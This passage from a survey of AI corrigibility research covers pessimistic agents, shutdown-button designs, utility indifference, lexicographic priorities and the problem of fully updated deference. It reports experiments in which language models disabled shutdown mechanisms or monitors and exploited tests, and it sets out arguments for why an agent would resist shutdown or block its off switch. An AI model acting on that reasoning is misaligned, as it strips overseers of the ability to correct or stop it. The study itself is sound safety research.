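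Kosoy's result is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's in one respect, because the agent approaches the best possible performance and not just the mentor's. But it assumes finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) allows infinitely many states and gives the agent no list of world-models. The agent asks its mentor when its situation is too unlike those it has seen, and otherwise relies on what it learned in similar ones. Its average regret and its rate of asking both go to zero.

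How quickly the upper bound on average regret falls depends on how many features the agent needs to compare situations. The bound on total regret over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of these features, or dimensions. Halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

### Caution from an average

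Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that averages over its hypotheses instead of acting on the worst one. They let the agent believe that rewards could be as low as a large negative number, −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent considers −L very unlikely in familiar conditions but can't rule it out in new ones. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent expects 0.9 per step from its current behavior. It will switch to a new plan that would otherwise earn 1 per step only if it puts the chance of getting −1,000 per step forever below about 1 in 10,000.

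A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or lower. Mentors also take over at random for a while so that the agent can learn from them, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to match its best mentor and, unlike Cohen and Hutter, show how fast. They also prove that the agent's own policy won't trigger a simple, checkable event before a mentor has done so. A larger L makes the agent more cautious but weakens the performance guarantee, because most terms in the upper bound on its losses grow with the square of L or faster.

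Imprecise probability is an older way to act on the worst case. The agent has several priors and doesn't treat any as more likely than the others. It chooses the action whose lowest expected value across these priors is highest. If one prior gives a 0.9 probability that the user wants the files deleted and another gives 0.5, the file assistant will not delete them until it has seen three signs in favor of deletion. With the first prior alone, it would need only one. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses a similar rule, but its set of hypotheses comes from a single prior and can shrink as the agent sees more evidence.

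Ebtekar and Cohen regard their agent as an alternative to methods with several priors, since one sufficiently broad prior can also represent ignorance about new situations. But the two approaches overlap in one variant of their design. Some of the agent's world-models leave part of the probability unassigned, and the agent can treat that part as the probability of receiving the worst possible reward. This calculation is an example of the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities don't add up in the usual way.

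### Scientist AI

The theorem about harm assumes that the filter reports its probabilities honestly, but a filter with goals of its own might misreport them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals, as a guardrail for other AI systems. The guardrail would block an action when the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. If a safety rule has several interpretations and some of them suggest harm, it would favor the safest option.

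LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, is developing the idea. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest argument so far for its safety. They would label most training text as claims, so that the system learns "someone wrote X" instead of "X is true" and has to work out whether X is true. Training would reward the system for matching the Bayesian posterior, and never for the effects of its answers.

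Their theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. They group possible predictors by training score. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

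The proof takes a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance of occurring and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and a single hidden cause could produce all the errors together. They admit that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small.

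The 2026 guardrail averages over theories instead of using the worst plausible one, and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by too large a factor. In the worked example, the action adds 0.003 percentage points to the average chance of harm. If the chance without the action is 0.001%, the odds roughly quadruple and the guardrail may well block it. If the chance is already 1%, the odds hardly change and the guardrail allows the action, even though one plausible theory predicts a 30% chance of harm.

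The pessimistic filter therefore guards against an honest system that is mistaken about the danger, while the 2026 theorem is about a system that has acquired hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the argument doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built around the predictor. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio said he believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its guarantees. Wiblin notes that critics doubt the approach would be so solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

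### Missing theories, undefined harms and too much caution

All the results that rely on Bayesian updating require the true theory to be on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter reply that the list can include every world-model that a computer program could approximate, which makes the assumption easy to accept. But no computer can update beliefs over such a list exactly, and a longer list also requires more caution. With a million equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, the filter has to account for any theory with a probability above 0.00000005. If the true theory is missing, the agent may settle on the theories closest to it, and these might not predict the harm. Bengio and colleagues hope that future methods can work with partial theories, much as people do when they cautiously imagine what might go wrong, but they leave this problem open.

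A second objection is that someone has to define harm. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by relying on a mentor who doesn't cause it. The harm filter can't avoid it, but it can treat different readings of a safety rule as competing hypotheses and act on the most worrying one. For example, "harm" could mean either actual harm or harm that appears in the records. As long as the records are accurate, the evidence fits both meanings, so a pessimistic filter would probably take both into account and could block the first attempt to tamper with the records. This only works if one of the hypotheses describes the harm that people care about. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues conceded that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but replied that their definition can be imperfect because training never optimises the predictor against it.

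Excessive caution is the most serious practical problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One example is the twin world-model, which the agent could refute only by causing the event. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their solution is the mentor, who can show the agent that an action is safe. Bengio and colleagues suggested the same remedy for their filter in 2024. Without a mentor, a pessimistic agent can fall into the same turn-off trap as the cautious controller.

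A mentor solves the problem only for things the mentor is willing to do. An agent that waits for a precedent won't be the first to try a promising new medical treatment. Refusing to act can also cause harm. An assistant that leaves old files alone does little damage, but a patient could die if a hospital system withholds a warning about a drug. The 2026 guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that situations where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

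## Acceptance of correction that does not depend on uncertainty

The robot in the off-switch game and the pessimistic agent both defer because they are uncertain, so either may stop deferring as it learns more. Other researchers want an agent that accepts correction for reasons other than uncertainty. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though rational agents usually have reasons to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences.

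*Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, argues that an agent can't treat the possibility of its own flaws as just another uncertainty to average over. Its designers may have made a mistake in the formula by which it learns from them, and it can't find that mistake by applying the formula. The agent should therefore see itself as its designers see it, as unfinished and possibly flawed in ways it can't detect, and check with them before it does anything drastic or new. The article gives no formal version of this reasoning. It also warns that an agent trained to reason this way might seem corrigible while it is weak and behave differently once it is more capable, so it recommends specific safeguards as well.

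### Five requirements and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues set out five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates them roughly as follows:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or get anyone else to press it.
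4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

A large reward for shutting down would meet the first two requirements but break the third, because the agent would try to provoke a shutdown. Armstrong (2010) had already suggested a subtler approach in *Utility indifference*. He imagined an AI guarded by someone with a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would try to seize the explosives or control the guard, but an AI that didn't care whether the explosives went off would have no reason to do either.

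For a shutdown button, let N be the agent's utility from normal operation and S its utility from shutting down. If someone presses the button after action a, the agent receives S plus a compensation of

E[N | a, not pressed] − E[S | a, pressed]

If q is the probability of a press, the agent's expected total is

(1 − q) E[N | a, not pressed] + q E[N | a, not pressed] = E[N | a, not pressed]

The probability q has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing simply from making a press more or less likely.

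However, the agent now ranks its actions as if nobody will ever press the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists making the agent want to preserve the switch among the aims of this research, but compensation alone doesn't do this. The agent would scrap a part that only matters during shutdown if doing so helped its task even slightly, and it has no reason to build helpers that obey the button. It may also want to control when people press the button. Suppose a task succeeds half the time, for a value of 1, and is otherwise worth 0. If the agent arranges for someone to press the button whenever the task fails, an unpressed button means success, and the agent's expected total rises from 0.5 to 1. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet been shown to meet all their requirements.

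### Why a useful agent cares about its button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved theorems that suggest the difficulty is general. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise them, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. To tidy files well, for example, an assistant must rank many outcomes, and it would be a coincidence if it always ranked those with and without a shutdown exactly equal. The problem is worse with patient agents, which may accept a worse outcome now in order to control the button later.

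Thornley's proposed solution is to give the agent incomplete preferences. Someone may have no preference between two careers, and still have none after one of them offers slightly more pay. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would then prefer the better-paid career. Thornley's agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. Shutdown makes a history shorter, so the agent has no preference between being shut down and carrying on, and it won't give anything up to avoid shutdown. It can still prefer good work to bad over any given length of time.

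Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that such an agent may do its task less well, and that it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of staying on, it would still prepare as though it were going to stay on.

### Strict priority for the shutdown instruction

Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent's preferences about shutdown complete but put them above all its other preferences. In their model, an act has two parts: whether the agent shuts down, and what it does about its task. The agent must never block a shutdown the human wants or cause one the human doesn't want. Its preferences about shutdown must also be independent of its preferences about the task. Given the usual rationality assumptions, this independence makes utility the sum of a shutdown term and a task term. Benavoli and colleagues prove that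 the agent can then meet all the requirements only if the shutdown term depends on the human's current instruction. One way to meet them is to give the agent a bonus K for obeying, with K larger than any possible difference in task utility.

The robot may not learn this from data. If the examples don't record what the human instructed, the robot learns whichever preference is more common. If people usually want it to stay on, it will block shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building in the shutdown part and letting the robot learn only the task part.

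A finite bonus also fails when there are enough tasks. Suppose the bonus K is 11 and the value of each task can vary by at most 10. The robot obeys when one task is at stake, but two tasks can be worth 20, so it may evade shutdown to finish them. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, and the robot could no longer tell good work from bad. The solution is for the robot to compare acts first by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and to consider the task only to break ties. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words the same way, letter by letter. They are also called non-Archimedean, because no number of task gains adds up to a gain in obedience. Benavoli and colleagues show that this ordering meets their requirements for any number of tasks.

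The proof assumes that the robot knows the instruction and can choose with certainty whether to shut down. Benavoli and colleagues allow for human error only in judgements about the task, on the grounds that the shutdown instruction is easy to understand. It is reasonable to assume that people understand what the button means, but they can still be wrong about when to press it.

Training does not reliably produce this order of priorities. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on language models that are no longer current, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages.

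### Five utilities in order of importance

Nayebi extends priority from one instruction to a set of five utilities. The motivation is an impossibility result for agents that maximise a single stream of reward. Suppose such an agent can shut down for a reward of zero, and that some disasters carry a positive reward. The agent will resist shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than shutting down. If it can also tamper with its reward so that it is always more than twice the normal maximum, it has a strong reason to do so.

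Nayebi's assistant instead maximises a weighted sum of the five utilities in the table. The example weights meet Nayebi's conditions when the task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest nonzero caution penalty is 0.5.

| Utility | What the assistant receives | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 10 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing | 7 |
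| Truthfulness | +1 if all its statements are true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Caution | A penalty for changing what other goals could achieve, averaged over several measures | 5 |
| Task | The value of the outcome | 1 |

Theorem 1 covers a single decision, for which the best policy is always to wait for approval, leave the off switch as it was, say only true things, and pursue the task within those limits. By waiting instead of acting, the assistant gains 2 × 10 = 20 from deference. Acting can gain at most 19 (12 from truthfulness, 5 from caution and 2 from the task). The switch utility can't favour acting as long as waiting leaves the switch alone. Unlike the result in the off-switch game, this one holds whatever the human knows and however often they make mistakes. But this is partly because the theorem assumes much of what it concludes, since it starts with an assistant that values waiting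 most.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can be harmful on average and that a beneficial one can fail to be corrigible. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human stops every action they expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average. The first assumption fails if the human approves every request.

Theorem 2 allows for errors. If the assistant's estimate of its total utility is never wrong by more than m, and its plan falls short of the best one by at most c, then the chance that it acts without approval, lies or has a side effect that the caution utility penalises is at most C(c + 4m). C depends on the gaps between the weights and is 3.2 in this example. Even with perfect planning, the theorem guarantees a failure rate below 1% only if m is below about 0.0008, and total utility here ranges from −29 to 17. Nayebi's abstract describes the error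 as a mean square, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible situation, including rare ones with little data to learn from.

Theorem 3 extends the result to many steps, but its conditions are very restrictive. The gaps between the weights must be larger than the most that later steps could add. This is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/11, so that a reward one step ahead counts for less than 1/11 as much as a reward now. The limit on failures also grows quickly with time, because late mistakes barely affect the discounted total, so a nearly optimal plan may contain many of them. With a discount factor of 0.05, the limit after ten steps is about 5 × 10¹¹ times larger than after one. The theorem also limits the chance that people gradually lose control, but the limit for a nearly complete loss within ten steps is about 95%. The guarantee of a benefit requires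 every safe outcome to have the highest possible value and the errors to be zero.

The theorem is therefore of little use for an agent that plans ahead. It also doesn't prove that agents created by the assistant will be corrigible, because Nayebi assumes they inherit the same five utilities. If an attacker changes those utilities, no general procedure can determine whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. In 2025 Nayebi called the framework implementable and suggested ways to measure each utility in a language model, but the 2026 version describes it as a guide to what developers should estimate, not a ready solution for current models.

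### Scoring actions as if the agent had refused

Hudson looks for a way to make almost any goal corrigible without making the agent worse at pursuing it. In Hudson's example, a robot in a grid must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request in order to reach its target. A button elsewhere disables the tile. If the designer forbids the robot to refuse requests, it takes a detour to push the button. If the designer rewards it for shutting down, it keeps crossing the tile until a request comes.

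Hudson's transformation has four steps. The designer first scores each action by the total future reward expected from it under the original goal, and has the agent care only about the score of its present choice. This alone changes nothing, since pushing the button still scores well. The designer then gives the agent a free option to refuse any update, so a detour to the button only wastes time. Next, the designer gives each action the score it would have if the agent refused updates, whether or not the agent actually refuses them. Finally, the designer adds a small bonus, δ, for accepting updates.

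Suppose the target is worth 32, each step multiplies its value by 0.95, the direct route takes 10 steps and the route by the button takes 14. The tile triggers a request 90% of the time, and δ is 8.

| Choice | Score under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse updates | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Button first, refuse updates | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Button first, accept updates | 15.6 | 23.6 |
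| Direct route, accept updates | 1.9 | 27.2 |

The robot now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. Its option to refuse is real, but it never gains by using it.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would be the same if its goal were guaranteed to survive every update. Until the first request, the agent achieves the original goal as well as an agent that simply pursued it, and no other corrigible goal does better. The agent will also let people interrupt it partway through an action. It has no reason to tamper with its own goal, because it receives its score after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

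The proofs assume that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. Hudson notes that blocking updates must have at least some disadvantage for the agent, since the transformation doesn't discourage interference that has none. A version for agents that create other agents penalises creating incorrigible ones, but it requires a list of the actions that would create them.

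Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times on a grid like the one above. In the two settings where a request was possible, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs, about as often as requests came. Every other agent accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs, and the agent that couldn't refuse usually disabled the tile first.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do this. When the prompt gave passing the tests as the goal, the models disabled the monitor 73% of the time. When it gave the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still tried to exploit the tests in 92% of cases, so the transformed goal made them easier to stop but did not improve their behavior on the tasks. The experiment also relied on prompting,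 which provides weaker evidence than training the models on the transformed goal would.

### What the agent still has to judge

These agents still need accurate beliefs about the world. In practice, a robot has to tell a real shutdown instruction from a forged one, a problem that the model of Benavoli and colleagues does not include. Hudson's definition covers only updates that arrive through designated channels. In the grid, the agent was meant to disable a second tile that was not a designated channel. A corrigible agent is therefore supposed to resist some attempts to stop it, and it may resist a genuine one by mistake.

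The agent also has to judge what would interfere with its off switch. Nayebi's assistant calculates the switch and caution penalties from its own belief state. Suppose an old folder contains a script that the off switch needs, but the assistant gives this a probability of 0.001. With the weights above, the two penalties for deleting the folder total at most 0.012. If the deletion is worth 0.1, the assistant proposes it, and a user who has forgotten the script will agree.

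A caution penalty this small violates one of the theorem's conditions, and Nayebi suggests two ways to deal with it. The designer can round every nonzero penalty up to a minimum, or ignore penalties below a threshold. Rounding up would save the script but would probably also block nearly every other action, since few actions have exactly no side effects. If penalties below a threshold are ignored, the assistant deletes the folder. Neither method helps if the assistant has never considered that the switch might need a script.

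The safety of Hudson's agent depends less on its beliefs. Accepting updates always scores δ more than refusing them, however wrong the agent's predictions are. But its choice of route depends on whether it believes a refusal would work. If it thinks a quarter of refusals would fail, the score of the direct route falls from 27.2 to 22.9, below the 23.6 for pushing the button first. The agent then pushes the button, which disables the tile, so the update requests it would have accepted can no longer arrive.

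Defenders can reply that they claim only that an agent that has beliefs doesn't become less willing to accept correction as it grows more confident about what people want. The three designs achieve this within their assumptions. In the off-switch game, the file assistant stopped asking an error-prone user once it was confident enough. With the weights above, by contrast, confidence affects only the task utility, which can change the total by at most 2, while waiting is worth 20.

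Beliefs about an off switch should also be easier to get right than beliefs about preferences. Designers choose and can test the channel, and a switch that cuts the power works even if the agent doesn't recognise an order. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a shutdown instruction is fairly clear and that people already know how to make stopping safe, for instance by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could estimate what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. These replies are good for a simple button but less convincing when the correction is a new goal or an instruction in ordinary language, which the agent has to interpret.

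### The cost in usefulness

Nayebi's assistant asks permission for everything, which can lead to worse outcomes if it can't tell the user what it knows, as in Garber and colleagues' example. The caution utility may be a bigger problem because any side effect it counts outweighs the whole task. If one of its measures is whether the user can still open the old files, the assistant will never propose deleting them, even when the user wants them gone.

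Strict priorities can also paralyse an agent when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot that puts "do not kill" above all else might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think a shutdown instruction largely avoids this problem. But a robot that gave strict priority to the probability of obeying future shutdown instructions would have the same problem, since raising that probability from 0.9990 to 0.9991 would matter more than any amount of useful work.

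In theory, Hudson's transformation reduces the agent's performance the least, because the agent works normally until someone asks for an update. But Hudson acknowledges that the agent could do serious damage before then, or block its own shutdown as a side effect. Hudson suggests adding some form of caution, such as Cohen and Hutter's pessimism, which would again depend on the agent's beliefs.

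## Whether deference lasts as uncertainty shrinks

A robot that defers only because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Built-in deference avoids this problem but often makes the robot less useful. It therefore matters how soon deference based on uncertainty ends and whether people are worse off when it does.

### How the incentive to ask declines

Suppose a value-learning robot repeatedly faces decisions about the same kind of action, and the human always decides correctly. The robot initially believes that the action's value to the human, U, follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 2. Each observation of the human reduces σ, while μ is held at 1 to isolate the effect of certainty. The table gives the robot's incentive to defer, Δ, before and after subtracting a penalty of 0.05 for interrupting the human.

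| σ | Chance that the action does harm | Δ | Δ less the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| 0.85 | 12% | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | −0.046 |

If asking carried no penalty, the robot would always have some reason to ask, although asking would be worth only about two millionths at σ = 0.25. With the penalty, the robot stops asking once σ falls below about 0.85. At that point it still sees a 12% chance that the action is harmful, but the harm it expects to avoid by asking no longer justifies the interruption. If each observation measures U with an error whose standard deviation is 2, the robot reaches this point after five observations.

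This is harmless if the robot's confidence is justified. At σ = 0.5, asking would prevent an average loss of 0.004 but cause a loss of 0.05, so the human is better off without the question. Good human assistants also stop asking about things they have learned. *Human Control* (2023) shows that an agent in an assistance game can know a person's values completely and still be sure to shut down whenever a vigilant human would request it. This holds if the agent also knows everything the human observes and can control whether it shuts down, and if the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Under these conditions, a request means that shutting down is best, and the agent can work this out for itself. Real people will sometimes request unnecessary shutdowns.

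Overconfidence is dangerous because the robot calculates Δ from its own belief. Suppose it believes that σ is 0.5 when its estimates are as unreliable as σ = 2 implies. About 31% of these actions do harm, and asking would have a net value of 0.346. But the robot calculates Δ as −0.046 and acts without asking. It can't detect the error from this calculation, and because it has stopped asking, it won't hear the answers that might have corrected it. A wrong model of how people behave is enough to produce this overconfidence.

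### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that deference can fail well before the agent becomes confident. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, he imagines an AI that assigns a probability of one third to each of three possible utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No single outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI also believes that people's behaviour reflects the correct function, so if U₂ is correct, people left to themselves will produce outcomes that are fairly good under U₂.

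The AI comes to favour U₁ and starts acting on it, and its programmers try to switch it off. It treats this as evidence against U₁ and now gives even odds to U₂ and U₃. It could carry on with U₁, gamble on one of the other two, pursue a compromise between them, or shut down and leave the world to people. If a gamble or a compromise would on average achieve half of what is possible, and people would achieve 70%, the AI prefers to shut down, even though it could do much better than people if it knew the right goal.

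So far, this supports deference only where compromises work badly. If U₂ counted paperclips and U₃ counted staples, a universe filled half with each would score higher on either measure than anything people would plausibly do, so the AI would stay on.

But the AI could also avoid being shut down, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act on what it has learned. If this achieves all the possible value except the few per cent lost to time spent studying, it does much better than the 70% that people would achieve alone. An agent that defers only because it is uncertain therefore stops deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

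The stronger part of the argument is that the AI may resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. It compares whole plans, and the plan of staying on includes the benefit of everything it will learn later. Its uncertainty was supposed to make it defer, but it also makes that learning valuable, which gives the AI a reason to stay on. Yudkowsky adds that if people can predict that the AI will eventually want to run things without them, a sufficiently intelligent AI can predict this too, and will act as if it had already reached that conclusion.

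This is consistent with the rule that an agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. The AI doesn't know whether it will settle on U₂ or U₃, but it can foresee that it will settle on one of them, and that it will achieve more in either case if it is still running.

The same reasoning applies to the AI's prior and its rules for interpreting evidence. Together they determine which goal it would settle on after seeing all the evidence it could collect. If the designers find a fault in those rules and try to correct it, the AI has the same reason to resist as an AI with a fixed goal does.

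### Information without a veto

In the off-switch game, the robot can get the human's information only by giving the human a veto. Its preference for waiting therefore doesn't show that it values the veto itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

A small calculation separates the two. Let μ = σ = 1, and suppose the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whatever is at stake. A perfect decision is worth E[max(U, 0)] = 1.083 on average, and a decision that is always wrong is worth E[min(U, 0)] = −0.083. The veto is therefore worth

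0.95 × 1.083 + 0.05 × (−0.083) = 1.025

Acting without knowing U is worth 1, so the robot prefers to allow the veto. But if it could block the switch, learn U by watching the human, and then decide for itself, that would be worth 1.083 minus the utility lost by watching. The robot therefore prefers to block the switch whenever watching reduces its utility by less than about 0.058.

This threshold is the human's error rate multiplied by the average absolute value of U, or 0.05 × 1.167. If the human never made mistakes, it would be zero and the robot would gain nothing by blocking. It rises as the human makes more mistakes or the decisions become more important. Watching doesn't need to reveal everything to be worth as much as the veto, about 1.025. It only needs to halve the variance of the robot's belief.

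The value of information gives an agent a reason to grant a veto only when the veto is the best way to get that information, and in this example it no longer is. Even a robot that could watch without blocking the switch would have a reason to remove the veto afterwards, because once it knew U, the human's mistakes would lower its expected payoff by about 0.054 and the human's correct decisions would add nothing.

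These figures are for one action. Shutdown also ends all the useful work the robot expects to do later, so its incentive to prevent a mistaken shutdown could be much larger.

Stuart Russell's reply appears with Yudkowsky's answers in Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell points out that staying on to observe is an action, so the off-switch argument applies to it. A robot might do harm just by continuing, for example by using scarce resources or blocking a train track. If it isn't certain that the human would let it continue, it should ask. If continuing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell doesn't see a problem with it.

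This works if the human always decides correctly, because the threshold is then zero. A human who makes mistakes may also be wrong about whether the robot should continue, so it works less well in that case. The robot will then compare the human's judgement on that question with what it could find out on its own.

### Whether the agent would be right to resist

Defenders of preference uncertainty ask whether the AI is right to think that people would be worse off if it shut down. If it is right, resisting shutdown serves people's own preferences. If it is wrong, the defenders look for the source of its false belief. In Yudkowsky's example, they think the source was a prior that gave the true utility function a probability of zero. A programming error could also cause the false belief, but such an error could ruin almost any design.

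A more serious possibility is that developers select systems for getting things done and care less about whether the systems' beliefs are accurate. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference combines two others, a bad prior and the competitive disadvantage of keeping an agent's beliefs well calibrated.

Russell similarly argues in Alexander's exchange that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out every better goal at the start. He adds that a prior can be slightly wrong without causing a disaster. If the AI settles on a goal that gives people at least 99.9% of the value they would get from the correct one, they will probably still do far better than they could by themselves.

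Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops exploring well before it is certain, once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, as the robot in the table did with a 12% chance of harm remaining. He believes that any learning rule people currently know how to state would by then have settled on a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about.

Alexander illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is. People try to persuade it to shut down by pointing out this uncertainty. The AI asks them which colour they like, learns that it is red, then kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

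The example is deliberately extreme, but Alexander maintains that the AI would also resist shutdown if its goal were wrong by only 1% or 0.1%. Russell's 0.1% measures how much value people lose, so the two claims are compatible. An AI with a slightly wrong goal might refuse to shut down and still leave people very well off. But if the goal resembles the correct one in nearly every respect and leaves out something essential, the loss could be enormous. Russell's figure assumes that the learning process has avoided such an omission, which Yudkowsky doubts.

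Alexander declines to judge between them, but suggests that they disagree about whether the AI could end up with a model of human preferences that is wrong and impossible to correct. Yudkowsky's argument succeeds if this could happen, and Russell's replies succeed otherwise.

Researchers also disagree about what deference is for. Many who work on corrigibility expect the first attempts at value learning to fail, and want deference as a fallback. Preference uncertainty can't provide that fallback in the long run, because the agent's willingness to defer comes from the same learning process that may have failed. Yudkowsky says that even an AI with a perfect learning rule wouldn't let anyone stop it, although nobody would need to. He adds that if the designers had left out one line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it.

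Russell thinks that writing down how to learn people's preferences, rather than the preferences themselves, is real progress. He compares it to replacing a guess at the square root of an enormous number with an algorithm that finds it. Yudkowsky agrees that a good learning rule is probably much simpler than a full description of what people want, but he doesn't think anyone has found one.

Uncertainty doesn't seem to excuse designers from finding a learning process that reaches the correct answer when it has enough evidence. But uncertainty can still be very useful. An agent that doesn't yet know whether a user wants old files kept can avoid many ordinary mistakes by asking, and it may be a long time before the agent has nothing left to learn. Some optimists also hope that models of human preferences will improve quickly enough to keep up with more capable AI.

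### Can a Bayesian agent defer for ever?

A commenter on *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* offers a different defence. It is unreasonable to demand that a rational agent let people change its mind indefinitely without ever concluding that they are confused or dishonest. But a Bayesian agent can always be corrected, because its probabilities never reach zero, and people who protest for good reasons can make any hypothesis plausible again. About 30 bits of contrary evidence, or odds of roughly a billion to one, should also make an agent suspect that it has overlooked a hypothesis. The file assistant would need 19 signs to reach that point, since each sign changes the odds by a factor of three.

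The commenter supports this with the martingale property, which requires an agent's expected change in probability to be zero. The property doesn't imply, as the commenter claims, that the next update has a 50% chance of being downwards however confident the agent is. For example, a file assistant with a probability of 0.999 for deletion expects only a 25% chance that the next sign will favour keeping the files.

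The more important difficulty is that an agent stops deferring once it expects the downsides of asking to outweigh the benefits, which happens long before any probability reaches zero. After that, people have to notice the problem themselves and supply evidence without being asked, perhaps while the agent is already acting. The agent's model also has to treat what they supply as evidence. If the agent attributes every protest to confusion, it will learn little even from many protests.

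Searching for an overlooked hypothesis would help, but Bayes' rule doesn't require an agent to do this. The agent needs another reason to doubt its list of hypotheses as a whole, and it needs to act on that doubt before doing anything irreversible.

The post's author replies that a mechanism that stops working after enough updates isn't corrigibility, because corrigibility is meant to survive the designers' mistakes. The author and the commenter agree that deference based on uncertainty eventually ends. The commenter expects that by then a good agent will understand people's values at least as well as they could explain them, but the author wants protection in case the agent isn't as good as it seems. Some defenders see the end of deference as desirable, since a drunk or a small child shouldn't be able to switch off an important system at will.

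### Keeping the agent uncertain

If deference fades because σ shrinks, designers could try to keep σ from shrinking. Unwarranted uncertainty makes a robot less useful, but the loss looks small compared with the possible gain in the example where asking reduces the payoff by 0.05. A robot that always asks loses 0.046 per decision if its confidence at σ = 0.5 was justified, and gains 0.346 if σ should have been 2. Asking is worthwhile if there is more than about a 12% chance that the robot is overconfident in this way.

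But artificial uncertainty also makes learning without permission more attractive. With the human who is wrong 5% of the time, raising σ from 1 to 2 increases the threshold for blocking the switch from 0.058 to about 0.090. The robot has more to learn and believes more is at stake when the human makes a mistake.

Designers could instead try to convince the agent that observation won't teach it anything more. Yudkowsky argues that this undermines the agent's reason for deferring. The agent defers because it believes people will act well under whichever utility function is correct. If so, their behaviour must depend on which function that is, and the agent can learn by watching them. If people would behave the same way under all the remaining functions, and this would work well under each, the agent can probably find something that works even better under all of them. And if its uncertainty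 has nothing to do with human behaviour, people can't resolve it, so the agent will average over the possibilities and treat the average as its goal.

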